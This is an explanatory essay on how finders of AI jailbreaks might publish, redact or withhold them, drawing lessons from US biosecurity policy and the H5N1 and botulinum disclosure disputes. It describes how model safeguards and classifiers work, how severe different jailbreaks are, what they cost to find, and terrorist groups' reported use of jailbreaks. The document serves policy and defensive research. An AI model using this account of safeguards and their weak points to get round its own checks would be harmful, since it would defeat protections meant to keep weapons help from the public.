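# Publishing, Replicating or Withholding Dangerous AI Jailbreaks

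## What is a jailbreak, and what are the choices once one is found?

An AI jailbreak is a technique that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The targets are mostly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products, which answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. The same information about microbes or computer networks can help a vaccine laboratory or a hospital's security team, or someone who wants to spread a disease or shut the hospital down. Developers try to block the dangerous uses and leave the rest open, but many people, including criminals, hobbyists, academics and the developers' own staff, look for ways around the safeguards. Whoever finds a serious jailbreak has to decide what to do with it. The developer needs the details to fix the model, other researchers could learn from them, and the public has an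 interest in hearing that a product it uses is unsafe. But anyone who wants to do harm could use the same details, possibly within the hour.

### Safeguards, and what a jailbreak does to them

Safeguards are the training, classifiers, access limits and monitoring that keep people from misusing a model. No single one is reliable, so developers combine them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same safeguards for OpenAI's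 Astra model, with a stricter limit for accounts the company considers high-risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is directly available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A jailbreak strong enough to defeat Fable's safeguards would give anyone who used it the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, and perhaps more.

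Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. To miss fewer dangerous requests, Anthropic sets them to block many that are probably harmless, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. The margin also blocks legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much ordinary work, but kept blocking virology and toxicology work that could be used for harm.

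A jailbreak may get past one layer of defense and fail at the next. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's training failed on the other 8.5%, but in live use an attacker would still have to get past the classifiers. Even so, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof.

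### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock, which varies enormously. Suppose, for example, that a bakery chain runs an AI assistant for its customers. The assistant has access to the chain's forty secret recipes and has safeguards to protect them. These include a classifier that, as a precaution, the chain has set to block nearly all questions about baking.

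- **Minor jailbreak.** A customer finds a wording that gets the assistant to explain why dough rises. The classifier should have blocked the question, but any cookbook has the answer. The customer has got into the safety margin and no further.
- **Narrow harmful jailbreak.** Another customer finds a wording that produces the recipe for the chain's rye loaf. It fails for every other recipe. A real secret is out, but only one.
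- **Universal jailbreak.** A third customer finds a technique that works for whichever recipe they name. They can go through the whole book, and can come back with questions when the loaf collapses.

An attacker gains most from a jailbreak that keeps working through follow-up questions, because making a weapon is a long process with plenty of chances to go wrong. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) describes universal jailbreaks as ones that let a user carry out harmful processes needing many exchanges with the model, and contrasts them with a one-off toxic answer.

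Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity, since the narrowness limits the attacker. That seems right on average but could be badly wrong in a given case, because a narrow jailbreak may unlock the one thing an attacker wants. Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found and reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, call limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields "still dangerous" in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026).

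Testers also use the word "universal" in different ways. Anthropic means a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A technique that works only in cybersecurity can therefore qualify. Many of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found by random search worked in only one field, while those that its experts put together more often worked in three or more. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It was still working on one in November, when the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, proposed a rating system (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI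 jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Four things a finder might disclose

Someone who finds a jailbreak has at least four separate pieces of information and can release some without the others.

The first is the bare fact that a jailbreak exists. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that it had a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged and took testers six hours to develop. Nobody can copy the attack from that description, but it is still a mild information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information) because attackers learn from it that a few hours of skilled effort can be enough.

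The next item is the class of technique, the general kind of trick involved. Naming the class is not necessarily much safer than publishing the prompts, the exact text that the finder typed in. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but rewrote them because they expected developers to have patched the widely circulated wordings. They found it more useful to assume that the underlying mechanism carries over from one model to another. A skilled attacker may therefore get more lasting value from a good description of the class than from the prompts, and so may a defender. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

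The exact prompts help unskilled people most, because anyone can paste them in. They work until the developer makes a change that stops them. Another tester also needs them to repeat the result exactly.

Finally, the finder has the harmful answers obtained from the model. Correct instructions for a weapon remain correct after the developer has fixed the jailbreak, and people can use them without an AI model. But the answers are also the best evidence of how serious the jailbreak is, since a chemist or biologist has to read them to judge whether they would work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and letting researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed.

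### From full publication to silence

The most open choice is full publication, in which the finder publicly posts everything, including the prompts. Other researchers can check the claim and build on it the same day, and the public gets proof that does not depend on anyone's word. The developer comes under strong pressure to act quickly, but learns the details no earlier than attackers do. Attackers can use the jailbreak until the developer fixes it. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, they may be able to use it forever, because the developer cannot recall or repair every copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider open posting unsafe for a powerful jailbreak, but say many finders post on the social network X anyway, partly because the alternative they are offered is a confidentiality agreement with no end date.

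Redaction means publishing a finding without the details needed to repeat it. FAR.AI did this in July 2026, when it tested four leading models. It published the number of universal jailbreaks it had found in each, the estimated cost of finding one, and shortened transcripts, and it sent the complete transcripts privately to the affected companies. It also withheld some attacks, according to its public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The public gained a comparison between companies. Finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would cost an estimated $14,000 or more for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists for them at all. Other researchers got the method and the figures, but have to take the withheld parts on trust. Attackers got a ranking of the weakest models, which is of some use to them because, as FAR.AI warns, people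 whom one model refuses may try another. It is probably not much use, since an attacker could learn the same thing about Grok 4.5 for about $58.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. Software security has worked this way for decades, and the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has taken in reports and arranged fixes since 1988. Developers benefit most from this arrangement, while researchers and the public have to wait for a published account. Attackers get little they can use before the fix, but if they have already found the same flaw, the embargo keeps users from learning that they are in danger. Coordinated disclosure also requires someone at the developer to receive the report, and few AI companies have a proper channel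 for jailbreaks.

A finder can also share the details only with a small group of vetted researchers. OpenAI has worked with the UK AI Security Institute on similar terms, though in that case the developer did the sharing. OpenAI says it gave the institute's team unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the model with certain guardrails removed, which the team used to search for universal jailbreaks in the biosecurity defences. This kind of sharing gives the developer expert scrutiny and lets researchers in the group repeat one another's tests. Researchers outside the group get nothing to work with, and the public gets at most a summary. Attackers get nothing unless someone leaks the details, but each person added to the group makes a leak slightly more likely.

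Silence is the least open choice, and it takes two forms. The finder may tell nobody, which leaves the developer unable to repair the model and the public unaware of the weakness. Or the finder may report to one developer under an agreement that forbids telling anyone else. That developer can then fix its own model, but a competitor with the same weakness may never hear of it. Silence doesn't help attackers, but how much it protects anyone depends on how hard the jailbreak is to find again. For some of the attacks that worked in FAR.AI's tests, a person could find the building blocks online in about fifteen minutes, so keeping quiet about them would achieve almost nothing. Silence would protect people more if the technique had taken a specialist team months to find.

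### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Jailbreaking now happens outside the laboratory. The best-documented case comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models to help design explosive devices, troubleshoot weapons and review attacks afterwards. In Small Wars Journal (2026), interviewees describe getting round safeguards with jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that ISIS liaisons trained commanders to bypass the filters.

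These are former fighters' own accounts of earlier models, and they do not establish how much the AI added or how much of the help required a jailbreak. Some of the help was bad. When one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film, eighteen fighters died in training. Still, the interviews are direct evidence that an armed group valued getting past safeguards enough to organise lessons in it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Russian cybercriminals' use of jailbreaks.

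Testers keep finding universal jailbreaks in leading models, though finding them takes much more work at the best-defended companies. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, and a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies puts the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, aiming to find them before attackers could. FAR.AI's toolkit then found none in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by early August someone had found one that got the model to assist with cyberattacks. The toolkit used mostly public techniques and left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so its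 failure to find a universal jailbreak was not strong evidence that none existed. If universal jailbreaks for the strongest models keep getting rarer and harder to find, each one will be worth more to an attacker, and a careless disclosure will do more harm.

Anyone who has such a jailbreak must decide whether to disclose it, and if so, which parts, to whom and when. Everyone who hears of it must decide whether to replicate the result, meaning to repeat the test independently to see whether it holds. Without replication, a developer can play down a true report and a finder can exaggerate a weak one, but replication gives the technique to more people. By default, the finder decides, unless a government intervenes or the finder has signed that right away to a developer. The United States intervened in June 2026, when its response to an unpublished jailbreak report led Anthropic to suspend Fable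 5 for every user.

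## How has biology overseen research that could be misused?

The United States has spent more than two decades writing rules for life-science research that others could misuse, and replaced most of them in July 2026. Officials have relied mainly on their control of research funding and have rarely tried to stop publication. At least one proposal would extend the rules to language models, so it matters which parts depend on conditions that jailbreak research lacks.

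### Classify it or leave it open

The history begins in physics and engineering. By the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting militarily useful results from open university research, and in 1982 a committee chaired by Dale Corson reported on the problem. According to the National Academies' 2017 review, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, the committee concluded that for most university research the benefits of total openness outweighed any near-term military gain to the Soviets, while some work clearly needed classification. Lighter restrictions might make sense for a small gray area in between, but only if the work met four conditions: it had a military use, the field was moving quickly from basic science to application, publication would give adversaries a short-term military benefit, and nobody outside the United States and friendly countries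 already had the knowledge. The last condition is still a good test of whether secrecy is worthwhile, and many jailbreaks would fail it.

President Reagan's administration did not take up the gray area. In 1985 he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and made classification the means of control where national security required it. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, including after the attacks of September 2001. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid someone to produce, with exceptions for nuclear weapons and some patent applications. Export controls can restrict what researchers pass to foreigners, but not what US citizens tell each other at home. Donald Kennedy, then editor of the journal Science, explained in 2005 that officials could advise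 against publishing a paper but had to classify it to forbid publication.

### From mousepox to a list of 15 agents

In early 2001, Australian researchers reported creating a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Some scientists thought the study added useful knowledge about infectious disease, while others worried that papers like it showed terrorists how to make biological weapons. That October, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media, and many people outside biology came to share the worry.

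The 2004 Fink report, written by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink, recommended that institutions review certain "experiments of concern" at the earliest stage of the research. The committee pointed out that by the time a scientist submits a manuscript, colleagues and conference audiences may already know most of what is in it. It left decisions about publication to voluntary self-governance by scientists.

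On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2005. Someone could misuse almost any result in biology, so the board coined the term "dual use research of concern", or DURC, for the small share that others could directly misapply to do serious harm. NSABB could not block a paper's publication. It reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, including two on H5N1 bird flu that set off an international dispute. When it suggested changes to the text of a paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, Science published the paper without them. In 2012 the government removed the review of specific experiments from the board's charter.

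Formal policies followed for funding agencies in 2012 and for research institutions in 2014. They applied to federally funded studies that used one of 15 listed agents or toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment. If the funder judged that the work posed a risk, it had to agree on a mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan could specify what the researchers would publish, when, and how widely they would distribute it. In 2017, after a pause in federal funding, a further framework, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), guided decisions on whether to fund research with enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers subject to these reviews found them slow and opaque, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

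In May 2024 the White House tried to simplify these rules with a single policy for both DURC and pandemic pathogens. More studies would need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too lax, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of The New York Times. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. Participants supported its goals but found key terms undefined and federal guidance missing, and one said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this".

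The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that month President Trump rescinded it in an executive order that also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. Officials missed the order's deadlines for a replacement. In September, Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, calling the delay "very disappointing".

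### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The earlier policies mostly put risky experiments under supervision. This one bars federal money for the riskiest, under the name "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, and could also have seriously harmful consequences for society:

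- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

These outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the older policies, but the list of 15 agents is gone. The harmful consequences may include an information hazard, so in principle the ban covers an experiment whose main danger is what readers could learn from it.

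Agencies can still fund research that might reach one of the outcomes, but only after review. The lead scientist states in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, dangerous or potentially dangerous, and the institution certifies the answer. If the project may qualify, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits and write a plan for modifying the experiment so that it does not become the prohibited kind. The agency then sends the file to a single independent panel that serves the whole government. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases, and the funding agency then decides. The panel is independent of the project, and its members must have no conflicts of interest, but it is not independent of the government because federal agencies set it up and officials sit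 on it.

Most proposals will not reach the panel, because the scientist will attest that the rules don't apply. The panel may audit up to 25% of these attestations each year, but it doesn't have to audit any. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Funding agreements will also make compliance material to the government's payments, so a false statement could lead to a fraud claim. If an approved project unexpectedly starts to look like the prohibited kind, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

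The funding ban exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent, but the exemption no longer applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. The exemption has already caused some confusion. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) told staff that the policy also applies to computational work. This is partly right because institutions must evaluate all their life-science research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, but the funding ban is narrower. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

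The policy's wording on publication is mild. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" reviewing worrying manuscripts more strictly. If a journal asks authors to flag such work, the authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter. Institutions have a firmer duty to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not require journals to reject or redact any paper.

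Agencies seem to be behind schedule again. They had until 18 October to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, but by early December they had apparently announced neither. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a draft biosafety policy in August, but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) concerns a replacement for its older laboratory guidelines, not the July policy. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until the guidance and the review process exist, so the delay also holds up funding for experiments that the review body might have approved.

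### The dispute over the ban

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defends the policy on the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, argues on its web page about the policy that a single clear standard now replaces several complex and subjective ones, and that a public-facing panel will restore trust. There is a serious case for a ban, because an accident with an enhanced pandemic pathogen could harm huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. Some ethicists also argue that no precaution can fully allow for human error in a high-containment laboratory, and if they are right, a mitigation plan is not enough.

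Critics mostly object to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but thinks shutting down categories defined this broadly would hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather money went to safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally.

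Lipsitch's reaction does more damage to the claim that the standard is clear, because he wants tighter rules. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies implement it. That seems fair, because much depends on what counts as a seriously harmful consequence, and the policy's examples range from an uncontrolled epidemic to losses in trade.

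### Lists, money and training

Much of this argument is about how to replace a list. Several experts told the National Academies that the 2012 and 2014 policies were both too broad and too narrow. Harmless work with a listed agent could trigger a review, while a dangerous experiment with an unlisted one could go unnoticed. Mousepox virus was not among the 15 listed agents, so the rules written in response to the debate would not have covered the experiment that did much to start it. Lists also become outdated as the field produces new techniques. The 2026 policy largely fixes the narrowness by basing review on outcomes and consequences, but it gives up the main advantage of a list, which is that two institutions will usually reach the same answer. In 2024, the workshop participants had already complained that institutions would interpret the same vague rules differently.

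Another weakness, present in every version of the rules, is that they apply only to recipients of federal funding, and the usual penalty is losing that funding. A company, foreign laboratory or amateur without it can ignore the rules, though other laws may apply. Some workshop participants feared that stricter rules would push research into less regulated places. The 2026 policy goes a little further than its predecessors by requiring federally funded institutions to look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year. Everyone else is strongly encouraged to comply, with a hint that non-compliance may count against them if they later seek federal money. The policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

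The system also depends on scientists noticing that their own work is dangerous, and few are trained to do so. The National Academies found that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity. Tim Stearns, then a Stanford biologist, told them that a scientist could work at a very high level in research without ever engaging with the issue. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist, thought that journal editors and reviewers were no better prepared. Two specialists from Sandia National Laboratories also observed that researchers tend to overestimate the benefits of their work because they are enthusiastic about it, and can easily discount the risks because they lack specific information about adversaries. The 2026 policy requires annual training, which should help, but it still relies first on a written statement from the researcher, the person who most wants the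 project to go ahead.

### Could the same rules cover jailbreaks?

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposed applying the DURC criteria to AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, from the French centre CEA-Saclay, wrote a language-model version of each of NSABB's seven categories. For example, they replaced making a pathogen more harmful with making disinformation or cyberattacks more effective, and disrupting immunity with outpacing countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools. They replaced extending the range of hosts with enabling more people to attempt misuse. They concluded that research on large language models counts as DURC, though they did not want it banned. They recommended standard tests for abuse, independent human testing, publication of the results alongside each model, and rules for sharing responsibility between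 developers, users and others.

Some of these translations are strained. A virus that infects a new species and a model that is easy to copy have little in common except that both reach further than before. The conclusion is also too broad to be much use in telling one project from another. NSABB added the words "of concern" to separate a few dangerous experiments from ordinary biology, and a category that covers all language-model research makes no such distinction.

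The criteria fit jailbreaks better than they fit whole models. A jailbreak defeats a protective measure, much as a pathogen might resist a vaccine or escape a diagnostic test. Reviewers could ask how much harm a jailbreak enables, whether it works on other models and how easily an unskilled person could use it. They would also benefit from the 2026 policy's rule that an outcome matters only if serious consequences could follow. That rule would exempt minor jailbreaks from special handling but would plainly cover a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

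The Fink committee's case for early review also applies to jailbreak research that is planned in advance. Before testing begins, a university or a group like FAR.AI can decide who will hold the prompts, which specialist will judge the harmful answers and what the public will see. Mitigation plans under the 2012 and 2014 policies covered much the same questions.

Biology's controls would be harder to enforce on people who look for jailbreaks. They operate where a scientist needs something from someone else, such as a grant, an institution's approval, a dangerous pathogen or a secure laboratory. A jailbreak finder may need only a laptop and a little money. A hobbyist working at home submits no proposal, signs no attestation and has no future grant to lose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that controls tied to funding are missing for AI developers too, since private companies pay for most of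 the work. The 2026 policy would not forbid finding a jailbreak that got a model to explain how to achieve one of the seven prohibited outcomes, because the policy governs research with biological agents and largely does not cover purely computational work.

A 90-day review would also be too slow. Skilled testers can sometimes develop a universal jailbreak within hours, and an attacker might find the same weakness before the panel finished its review. But secrecy may not have to last as long as it does in biology. A published recipe for a more transmissible virus stays dangerous for years, whereas a developer can often block a jailbreak once it knows the details. Open-weight models are closer to the biological case because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

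The training problem is probably worse for jailbreaks. Someone who is good at getting past safeguards may know nothing about pathogens and be unable to tell a working protocol from plausible nonsense. A virologist who could tell the difference may not know how easily others could repeat the jailbreak. A finder's statement that a jailbreak is harmless or catastrophic is therefore weak evidence.

Developers and private funders can require confidentiality in return for special access or a grant, but many people who find jailbreaks take neither. The First Amendment strongly limits the US government's power to restrict what researchers communicate about work it has not funded, even if the results could help bioterrorists. Officials can therefore usually only ask an independent finder to hold back the details.

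## What happened when scientists were asked to withhold details?

The US government made its best-known request of this kind in December 2011, when it asked two journals to leave key details out of two papers on bird flu. The journals were willing to consider it on one condition, which nobody managed to meet, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012. In October 2013, another journal published two papers on a deadly toxin without the toxin's gene sequence, which remained unpublished for about 14 months. Redaction went more smoothly for the toxin, partly because far fewer people needed the missing information.

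### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Most had caught it from birds, and nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between mammals. Two teams with NIH funding tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Each team produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

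Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid". Counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States noticed. Fouchier had not broken any rules. His laboratory had met the safety requirements, and he had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. But those rules were mostly about containing viruses, and the new worry was about the release of information.

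Fouchier had sent his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, to review both before publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials passed this on as a non-binding request. In a joint article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the possible harm was unusually large because the details could help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus. They still wanted the main finding published so that countries could prepare in case such a virus arose naturally.

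### The plan for controlled access

The missing details had legitimate uses. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same genetic changes in samples from the field, and the results might help vaccine developers. The journals therefore agreed to consider publishing redacted papers only if the people who needed the full versions could get them. The US government began designing a system to provide that access.

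In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the problem. The journals had prepared full and redacted versions of both papers, and the participants read them under tight security. They tried to work out who would control access to the details, what someone would have to show to get it, how to send the details safely and whether they would stay confidential. Some participants pointed out that no practical system existed. The recipients would be varied and scattered around the world, and any system would have to satisfy national and international law. They also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could infer what was missing.

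The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health laboratories urgently needed the results. It preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that the participants thought delaying the whole papers would benefit public health more than quickly publishing parts of them.

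Some participants in the WHO study group had a stake in the outcome. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). But the US government, which had wanted redaction, ran into the same practical problems. In late March, officials told NSABB, which had asked about the access system, that they were still looking for one.

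Export law made the plan even harder. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, write that the government told NSABB redaction was not feasible, partly because of export controls, so the journals had to publish either all of the methods and results or none of them. US export rules largely exempt research that scientists make public, but scientists who agree to withhold results can lose the exemption. Sending the withheld details to a vetted laboratory in Vietnam, for example, might therefore have required a licence, even though publishing them would not have.

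### NSABB changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers. Members questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority no longer thought the papers would enable anyone to do serious harm in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. One author had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help with surveillance. The majority also feared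 that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was still dangerous. They thought his modified virus was as harmful as the original strain, which often killed people. They also doubted that the benefits would come soon. Surveillance systems could not spot a highly transmissible virus in time to stop it from spreading, and natural viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains.

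By the time the board changed its December recommendation in March, the papers had changed, and so had the evidence about their benefits. In December the members had recommended redaction while the government promised to get the details to those who needed them. By March there was no way to do this, and redaction would have meant keeping the details from almost everyone. In its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the board wrote that scientists could either communicate openly or face severe restrictions such as classification. It also conceded that judgments of risk and benefit are ultimately subjective, even when experts make them. The majority and minority agreed that the government still needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

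The US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice in April. Nature and Science published the papers in May and June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials had wanted to block his paper but had no law that let them do so directly. They turned to export controls, which the European Union uses to stop the spread of weapons technology, and argued that sending the paper to an American journal was an export. The rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified, although at other times he had presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines.

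At first Fouchier planned to submit his H5N1 paper without an export licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that scientists should not need export licences to publish, but lost in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, but only because Erasmus had already received its licence and so had nothing to appeal. The judges did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence, or whether the research was fundamental. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity and ethics, told Arms Control Law that scientists were still generally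 thought to need a licence, and that anyone who objected would have to sue before applying for one. Such a case could delay a paper for years, longer than most scientists could wait.

Export law was poorly suited to the problem anyway. Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta. Van der Bruggen thought that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though people abroad could read the article within minutes. He and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wanted a permanent commission that scientists could consult about the security aspects of their work. The government rejected this in October 2014 because it thought its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

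### The toxin that wasn't new

In October 2013 the Journal of Infectious Diseases published two papers from the California Department of Public Health. The department's scientists had studied bacteria from a baby with botulism and found what they took to be a new botulinum toxin, the first in more than 40 years, which they called type H. The available antitoxins did not stop it in their tests, so anyone who could make the toxin could have used it as a weapon with no treatment. The scientists consulted several federal agencies and withheld the gene sequence. The journal made an exception to its usual requirement that authors deposit such sequences in a public database.

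Branswell reported in Scientific American that the journal planned to add the sequence to the record once someone had developed an antitoxin. Fouchier thought the California team could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything, and asked, "Why rush now?" The deputy editor, David Hooper, replied that other scientists needed to know that the toxin existed. Hooper's argument seems better, because nobody starts work on an antitoxin to a toxin they have never heard of.

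The secrecy ended in December 2014, about 14 months after publication, when scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in a different journal. They already knew of unpublished tests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which an existing antitoxin had neutralised the toxin. In June 2015 the CDC and the University of Wisconsin published their full results, which CIDRAP reported, showing that a licensed antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and in cell cultures. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and the researchers thought "type H" was the wrong name. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team got a different result because it used an older and possibly weaker antitoxin made for the military.

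Replication by a small group was enough to find the mistake. Officials had sent the bacteria to vetted laboratories under existing rules for dangerous agents, so the CDC had its first results before the sequence was public. Critics of secrecy can cite a suggestion, recorded by the National Academies, that the error came to light only because a wide range of experts could see the information, but the dates don't really support it.

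Secrecy did slow research, however. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of NSABB, praised the authors and the journal for warning the public without helping poisoners. But he thought other laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before the papers came out. He also thought vetted researchers should have been able to get the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Instead, scientists had to work it out again. He proposed that an independent third party hold such data, or that a "sunset clause" require its eventual release, so that nobody could use security as an excuse to hold back competitors.

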